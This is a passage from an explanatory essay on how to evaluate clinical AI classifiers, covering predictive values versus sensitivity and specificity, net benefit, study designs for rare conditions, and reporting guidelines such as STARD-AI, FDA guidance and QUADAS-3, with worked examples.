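This is the strongest of the objections, because choosing between PPV and sensitivity does not answer it. A doctor with a good estimate of the individual patient's risk needs neither. But such estimates require far more data than most diagnostic studies collect. In a survey that Bossuyt cites, the median study had 119 participants, of whom 49 had the condition. Van Calster and colleagues mention older rules of thumb that call for at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group just to check a finished model.

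The data also have to be representative, or the researchers have to know how to correct them. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that logistic regression on case-control data correctly estimates how much each symptom or test result multiplies the odds of disease, but the probabilities it gives for individual patients still need correcting for prevalence.

### Treating accuracy as constant

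Feinstein, a physician, attacked the whole field of diagnostic research in a 2002 essay. According to a commentary by Choi, Feinstein held that the field rests on the false premise that a test's sensitivity and specificity are constant. He also objected to forcing diseases and test results into two categories, and to studies that assume an unrealistic prevalence of 50%.

Feinstein was right that sensitivity and specificity are not constant, as the variation across hundreds of meta-analyses confirms. Bossuyt, who defends the two measures, agrees that they are group averages and not fixed properties of a test. He points out that likelihood ratios must vary too, since they are calculated from the same fractions. He would like researchers to study the variation, because doctors could use a list of the conditions that tend to cause false positives.

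Models that estimate individual risk can also be inaccurate in new patients. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. Variation between populations is therefore a reason to check any measure in the deployment population, but not to prefer PPVs or risk models to sensitivity and specificity.

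### Defences of the two measures

Bossuyt thinks researchers should choose measures to suit the question. Interpreting one patient's result requires a predictive value or a likelihood ratio, but sensitivity and specificity are usually better for judging a test's quality or comparing two tests. His example is a hypothetical study of KLK2, a blood marker for prostate cancer, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 21%. A hospital that wants to use KLK2 to spare men a biopsy can see from the sensitivity that the test would miss 2% of the cancers.

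That is a fair defence, though the hospital would also need the prevalence to plan its service. The study's predictive values imply that about 31% of the men had cancer. Among 10,000 such men, a test that misses 2% of cancers would miss 62. At a prevalence of 1%, it would miss two, but about 7,800 men without cancer would test positive.

Bossuyt also warns against replacing sensitivity and specificity with a likelihood ratio alone. He imagines a version of KLK2 that is positive in 2 of 118 men with cancer and 1 of 2,193 men without it. Its likelihood ratio of 37 is excellent by many guides' standards, but the test misses 98% of the cancers, which is immediately clear from its sensitivity of 2%.

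Two readers defended sensitivity and specificity in the discussion below Harrell's post. Steve Pitts argued that they are intuitive and help students stop assuming that a positive result means disease. Clyde Schechter argued that doctors use the same test to screen healthy people and to confirm a suspected disease, and need to understand why a positive result means so much less in screening. Most of the doctors he deals with are shocked to learn how low the PPVs of screening tests are.

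Schechter also thinks that sensitivity and specificity are broadly the same in both uses, because they generally reflect a test's physical and chemical properties. This is the weaker part of the defence because of spectrum effects, but the teaching argument doesn't need sensitivity and specificity to be exactly constant.

### Net benefit

If the aim is to inform decisions, one can measure the value of the decisions directly. Net benefit does this by subtracting false positives from true positives, after giving each false positive a weight that reflects its harm. *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model*, on deaths after hip fracture, writes it as

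net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × threshold odds

The threshold odds are the treatment threshold divided by one minus the threshold. At a threshold of 10% they are 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary treatments cancels out the benefit of one correct treatment. At 5% they are 1/19. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor with that threshold regards an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

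Suppose a doctor has a treatment threshold of 10% and uses the running example's classifier on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. The classifier gives 90 true positives and 180 false positives. At this threshold, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, so the net benefit is (90 − 180/9)/1,000 = 0.07 per person. The result is equivalent to correctly treating 70 people and treating nobody unnecessarily.

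The doctor could also treat everyone or no one without using the classifier. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically valuable only if its net benefit is higher than that of both alternatives. Whether the running example's classifier meets this standard depends on the prevalence.

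| Prevalence | Net benefit of the classifier | Treating everyone | Treating no one | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.013 | −0.100 | 0 | Treat no one |
| 10% | 0.070 | 0 | 0 | Use the classifier |
| 50% | 0.439 | 0.444 | 0 | Treat everyone |

At 1% prevalence, the classifier does more harm than good, because its 198 false positives per 1,000 people outweigh its 9 true positives. At 50%, compared with treating everyone, it spares 400 people an unnecessary treatment but misses 50 who need one. If each miss counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, the harm is slightly greater than the benefit.

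Predictive values explain all three rows. A classifier is better than both alternatives only when the treatment threshold lies between one minus the NPV and the PPV, because otherwise the doctor would make the same choice after either result. In the running example, this range is 0.13% to 4.3% at a prevalence of 1%, 1.4% to 33% at 10%, and 11% to 82% at 50%. Only the second range contains the treatment threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the classifier is worth using at prevalences between about 2.4% and 47%.

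Manski is therefore right that the decision depends on predictive values, but they must come from the deployment population. A team that calculated net benefit directly from the half-and-half sample would conclude that doctors should treat everyone, which is the worst of the three choices at a prevalence of 1%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends weighting the net benefit when researchers have sampled cases and controls from a known group.

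Prevalence is easy to leave out of a net benefit calculation by accident. The paper on the Brier score gives net benefit as the true positive rate minus the product of the false positive rate and the threshold odds. This is correct only if both rates are shares of everyone tested. Many researchers use "true positive rate" to mean sensitivity. Using sensitivity and one minus specificity in that formula would give 0.88 for the running example at every prevalence.

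Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence, which makes its maximum 1. Van Calster and colleagues note that this helps in comparing studies with different prevalences, but the standardised value still depends on prevalence. In the running example, it is −1.3 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.70 at 10% and 0.88 at 50%.

### The 2025 guidance on medical AI

Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their guidance as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It assesses 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and recommends that every study report four things:

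- the area under the ROC curve
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurred
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, over a range of reasonable treatment thresholds
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome

Van Calster and colleagues advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden's index, the diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1 and the Matthews correlation. They consider sensitivity and specificity optional, along with PPV and NPV, and accept either pair as a description if researchers report both of its members. They regard predictive values as the more practical pair, for the same reason as Manski.

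Their main objection to these classification measures is that they are not "proper". A measure is proper if incorrect probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. For example, ADNEX's predicted risks were too low for the 894 women, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated them on the same data, keeping the threshold for advanced cancer surgery at 10%.

| | Original risks | Recalibrated risks |
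|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| PPV | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities but lowered accuracy and F1. It moved many women above the 10% threshold, which led to about 13 more cancers found and about 105 more unnecessary operations. Accuracy fell because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally. Using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each additional cancer found. Here there were about eight, so the exchange is very slightly worthwhile.

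The net benefit of 0.443 is high partly because 49% of the women had cancer. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The model adds 0.015 to that, and this gain could be larger or smaller in a hospital where a different share of women have cancer.

The guidance suits a model that researchers have tested on the patients it is meant for. In an enriched or case-control sample, the calibration plot and the net benefit are wrong unless researchers correct them with an outside prevalence. The area under the ROC curve and the plot of probabilities for each outcome group don't need that correction because, like sensitivity and specificity, they don't depend on the sample's prevalence. If a classifier returns only a positive or negative result, as the suicide alert in Sona does, there are no probabilities to plot, but researchers can calculate its net benefit from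 its sensitivity and specificity, a prevalence and a treatment threshold.

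## Study designs and reporting rules for clinical AI

A team that has not yet recruited patients can choose a design that measures PPV and NPV directly. It has to draw the patients from one defined group and, if it tests only some of them, record the fraction tested. The study-planning formulas in *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (Zhong, Hartman and Zhang, 2026) assume the simplest case, a sample drawn from the whole population.

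### How many people a direct measurement takes

The cost of consecutive enrolment depends on how many cases the researchers need. Holtman, Berger and colleagues, in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, use this formula:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

Dividing the number of cases needed by the prevalence gives the number of people to enrol. For example, inflammatory bowel disease affects about 1% of the children who see a family doctor about long-lasting stomach or bowel symptoms. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points (half the width of the 95% confidence interval), researchers need 61 cases, and therefore 6,146 children.

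At a prevalence of 1%, a study of 10,000 people would include about 100 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 points. Halving the margin to 3 points would take 40,000 people. Holtman and colleagues mention that about 1 in 170 adults who see a family doctor about a persistent cough has lung cancer, so a study would need about 17,000 such adults to include 100 cancers.

Zhong and colleagues set a minimum of ten expected cases, or 1,000 people at a prevalence of 1%. That minimum keeps their formulas stable, but ten cases are far too few for measuring sensitivity. If a classifier detected nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 60% to 98%.

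### Sparing people one of the two tests

Researchers can measure the PPV even if most of the 10,000 people skip either the classifier or the reference standard. The next table shows the effect for the running example at a prevalence of 1%. The intervals use the log-odds method and allow for chance variation in the number of cases.

| Design | People given the classifier | People given the reference standard | 95% interval for the PPV of 4.3% |
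|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive enrolment, both tests for everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.5% to 5.3% |
| Case-control sampling inside the cohort | 500 | 10,000 | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Reference standard for all positives and a tenth of negatives | 10,000 | 2,863 | 3.5% to 5.3% |

The running example's original study had only 200 people, yet its interval of 3.0% to 6.3% was not much wider than the one from a study of 10,000. However, calculating that interval required assuming that the prevalence was exactly 1% and that the 100 people with the condition and the 100 without it resembled those in deployment. The main benefit of enrolling 10,000 people is that researchers no longer need either assumption.

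In case-control sampling inside a cohort, everyone in the cohort gets the reference standard. In this example, the researchers then run the classifier on all 100 cases and a random 400 of the 9,900 other people. They count each of the 400 about 25 times, as Biesheuvel and colleagues did on a smaller scale with their leg clot data. Holtman and colleagues cite a large study of coughs in which researchers took blood from every patient. They later used the stored blood of 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without it to test devices that measure a marker of inflammation.

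Studying only a sample of the scans makes sense when classifying them takes most of the work. With AI it usually doesn't, because software can read thousands of stored scans quickly. Sampling would still save a lot of work if doctors read each scan with the software's help, since they would read 500 scans instead of 10,000. The researchers would also need an easy way to establish everyone's true status, such as a cancer registry.

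More often, the reference standard is the expensive part. Holtman and colleagues then prefer a two-phase design like the one in the earlier example of partial verification, where the 2,070 people who test positive and a random tenth of the rest receive the reference standard.

The PPV is as precise as if everyone had received the reference standard, because researchers have checked every positive result. Sensitivity is much less certain. The classifier misses ten cases, and a random tenth of the negatives will contain one of them on average. The sample has a 35% chance of containing none, in which case the researchers would estimate a sensitivity of 100%. If it contained two, they would estimate 82%.

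Most of the reference tests in this example go to people with false positives, so a more specific classifier would greatly reduce the number needed. At a specificity of 99%, only 189 people would test positive, and the total number of reference tests would fall from 2,863 to 1,170. Holtman and colleagues warn that patients may drop out between the two phases, especially if the reference standard is invasive. This biases the results if people who test positive drop out at a different rate from those who test negative.

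Researchers comparing two classifiers can avoid even more reference tests by running both on everyone and giving the reference standard only to people whom at least one classifier calls positive. Suppose they compare the running example's classifier with the stricter one from the section on comparisons, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. If the stricter classifier flags only people whom the other also flags, 2,070 reference tests are enough. The researchers would learn both PPVs and how many extra false alarms the more sensitive classifier gives for each extra case it detects. They would not learn either classifier's sensitivity, because nobody would look for cases that both missed.

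### Recruiting more people at high risk

A study needs fewer participants if it recruits more heavily from a group in which the condition is common. Suppose 20% of the deployment population are older people with a prevalence of 4%, and the rest have a prevalence of 0.25%, so the overall prevalence is 1%. A team that enrolled 2,400 older and 1,600 younger people would expect 100 cases among 4,000 people, while a representative sample would need 10,000 people to yield as many. The team would then weight the two groups to match the population.

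The weakness of this design is that only four of the 100 cases would be younger people, who account for a fifth of cases in the population. Holtman and colleagues point out that the overall estimate relies on the test being about equally accurate in both groups, which researchers can hardly check with so few cases in one of them.

According to Holtman and colleagues, conditions with a prevalence below 0.1% can be studied only with an ordinary case-control study or the routine records of millions of patients. Routine records show who received a diagnosis, but often not whom a doctor suspected of having the disease, so researchers can't reconstruct the group on which doctors would use the test. They also contain results only from tests that doctors already use, so researchers can't use them to evaluate a new AI system unless it can run on stored images or text.

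### What the reporting rules require

Most AI researchers work with existing data, so reporting is the main thing they can still control. The most widely used reporting rules are in STARD, a 30-item checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy. According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, more than 300 journals endorse it.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends STARD to AI. It was developed in consultation with more than 240 people and adds or changes 18 items. The main American rules are in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not legally binding.

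| Subject | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI 2025 | FDA 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whether participants formed a "consecutive, random or convenience series" | The same, plus the source of the data | How the researchers recruited people, and whom they excluded |
| Threshold | Its definition and rationale, and whether researchers set it in advance | The same | Range of scores, histograms and an ROC plot |
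| All four cells of the two-by-two table | Required | Required | Recommended |
| Measures | Authors choose, and give the precision | Authors choose, and give the precision | Sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios, with 95% intervals |
| Prevalence in deployment | No item | Whether the data match the expected distribution of the condition | No recommendation to state it |

STARD leaves the choice of measure open, and its first item lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the area under the ROC curve as examples. A paper on the running example could therefore comply with STARD while reporting a PPV of 82% and never mentioning that the condition is rare in deployment. But the paper would have to include the two-by-two table, so a careful reader could see that half the sample had the condition and recalculate the PPV. STARD also has items on the severity of disease in people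 with the condition and on the other diagnoses of people without it, which help readers judge whether a spectrum effect is likely.

Item 28 of STARD-AI comes closest to addressing prevalence. It covers whether the datasets "represent the distribution of the target condition" expected in the intended population. This is an improvement, but authors can satisfy it without giving a number, such as the deployment prevalence or a PPV calculated from it. "Distribution" could also mean the mix of mild and severe disease.

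Authors show that they followed a reporting checklist by listing where the paper covers each item. In one completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the team lists a paragraph on demographics and a passage on clinical relevance for item 28, and leaves the entry for intended sample size blank.

In its guidance, the FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity both as fractions and as percentages, such as 490/500 and 98.0%. It says that predictive values offer useful insight and that companies may also calculate them, but that "further discussion of these measures is beyond the scope of this document". The guidance's glossary has the formulas for the positive and negative likelihood ratios the wrong way round.

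The FDA is stricter than STARD about sampling. It reserves the word "specificity" for results in people from the intended population who don't have the condition, and wants companies to report results from other healthy people separately. A company could not, for example, test tuberculosis software on X-rays of healthy volunteers and call the result the software's specificity among patients with a cough. But for enriched studies of rare conditions, the FDA mainly advises companies in its 2007 guidance to consult the agency. Its 2022 guidance on radiology software is more specific and includes a warning about predictive values.

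The FDA warns against using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" when researchers have compared a new test with an imperfect existing test, and calls the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead. Unlike true sensitivity, positive percent agreement depends on prevalence. In the FDA's example, it falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the number of people without the condition quadruples, although neither test has become less accurate.

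### Judging bias with QUADAS-3

STARD covers what authors should report. Reviewers assess the quality of a study with a separate tool called QUADAS. Its previous version, QUADAS-2, included questions about whether researchers had enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and set the threshold in advance. The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026.

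It now has reviewers judge the risk of bias for each estimate instead of for the study as a whole, which is useful for enriched studies. In principle, reviewers could trust a study's sensitivity and specificity but reject the PPV calculated from the same table. They also begin by describing an ideal trial of the test and judge each study against it, which should make it easier to notice when the sample doesn't match the deployment population. None of the changes the university lists concerns prevalence or the choice of measure.

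### IDx-DR: a submission that adjusted for enrichment

IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, shows how a company can handle enrichment openly.

Partway through the trial, its organisers needed more people with the disease. Veeva's *A multi center study to evaluate performance of an automated device* describes how they began to seek out people with high blood sugar, who were at higher risk. A statistician who had not seen the software's results decided when to start this targeted recruitment.

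Recruiting this way could also change the mix of people without the disease, so the organisers had planned to correct the specificity. The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, lists both corrected and observed sensitivity and specificity among the primary outcomes. The correction used logistic regression.

The software correctly identified 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4% sensitivity) and 556 of 621 without it (89.5% specificity). A summary of the FDA file by Innolitics lists minimum targets of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which both the observed and corrected values met. The summary lists no targets for predictive values, but it gives a positive predictive value of 72.7% (173 of 238 positive results).

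That PPV comes from the uncorrected counts, and the sample's prevalence was 24% partly because researchers looked for people at high risk. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) states the prevalence alongside the PPV, so a doctor can see that the PPV may not apply to a different clinic. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 48% at a prevalence of 10% and 31% at 5%.

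### Planning for prevalence in prostate biopsies

Researchers can also decide how to deal with prevalence before they see any results. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) did so in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, for software that checks images of prostate biopsies for cancer. They planned to use 17 collections of images from several countries, and published their analysis plan before they fixed the software's design. They also committed to setting every threshold on the development and tuning data and not changing it afterwards.

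The study's main measures for detecting cancer are sensitivity and specificity, and it will also report the full tables of results. Six of its 17 collections are described as convenience samples. The other 11 consist of consecutive patients or used another well-defined sampling scheme. The plan is to correct positive and negative predictive values to the prevalence of a defined population only for these 11.

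This division is sensible, but even the well-defined collections differ in prevalence. About 35% of the slides from a Swiss laboratory contain cancer, compared with just over a quarter of those from a French one. Some laboratories also recorded diagnoses by slide and others by patient or by area of the prostate, so correcting each PPV will require a prevalence measured in the same unit.

The plan has two weaknesses. Mulliqi and colleagues call sensitivity and specificity "intrinsic properties of the test", but the evidence on spectrum effects contradicts this. They also plan to test the software separately on tissue that pathologists find hard to diagnose, which makes sense only if accuracy varies. The second weakness is that their main measure for grading cancers is a version of Cohen's kappa, which they acknowledge depends on prevalence. They can correct for prevalence in the 11 well-defined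 collections, but in the six convenience samples a low kappa could reflect either poor grading or an unusual mix of grades.

### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented study of software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It uses the counts from the running example, covers the STARD items on sampling, severity and threshold, and gives fractions as the FDA recommends. It also gives PPVs at stated prevalences, which none of these rules requires, and omits the sample's own PPV of 82%.

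> The test set was a convenience sample of 200 chest X-rays from one hospital's archive. It included the 100 most recent X-rays with a collapsed lung, found by searching the radiology reports. The other 100 came from emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness whose reports did not mention a collapsed lung. The study design therefore set the prevalence at 50%. Two radiologists who had not seen the software's results confirmed the status of every X-ray. The software classified an X-ray as positive at a score of 0.62 or above. The developers had chosen this threshold before the study, to give 90% sensitivity on 500 X-rays from another hospital. Sensitivity was 90% (90/100; 95% interval 83% to 94%) and specificity was 80% (80/100; 71% to 87%). The software detected 60 of 62 large collapses and 30 of 38 small ones. It gave a negative result for 41 of 45 normal X-rays and 39 of 55 with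 some other abnormality. The table gives predictive values for three possible prevalences. These values assume the same sensitivity and specificity in deployment, and their intervals treat each prevalence as exact.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| **Software positive** | 90 | 20 |
| **Software negative** | 10 | 80 |

| Prevalence in deployment | PPV (95% interval) | NPV (95% interval) |
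|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% (3.0% to 6.3%) | 99.9% (99.8% to 99.9%) |
| 5% | 19% (14% to 26%) | 99.3% (98.8% to 99.6%) |
| 10% | 33% (25% to 43%) | 98.6% (97.5% to 99.2%) |
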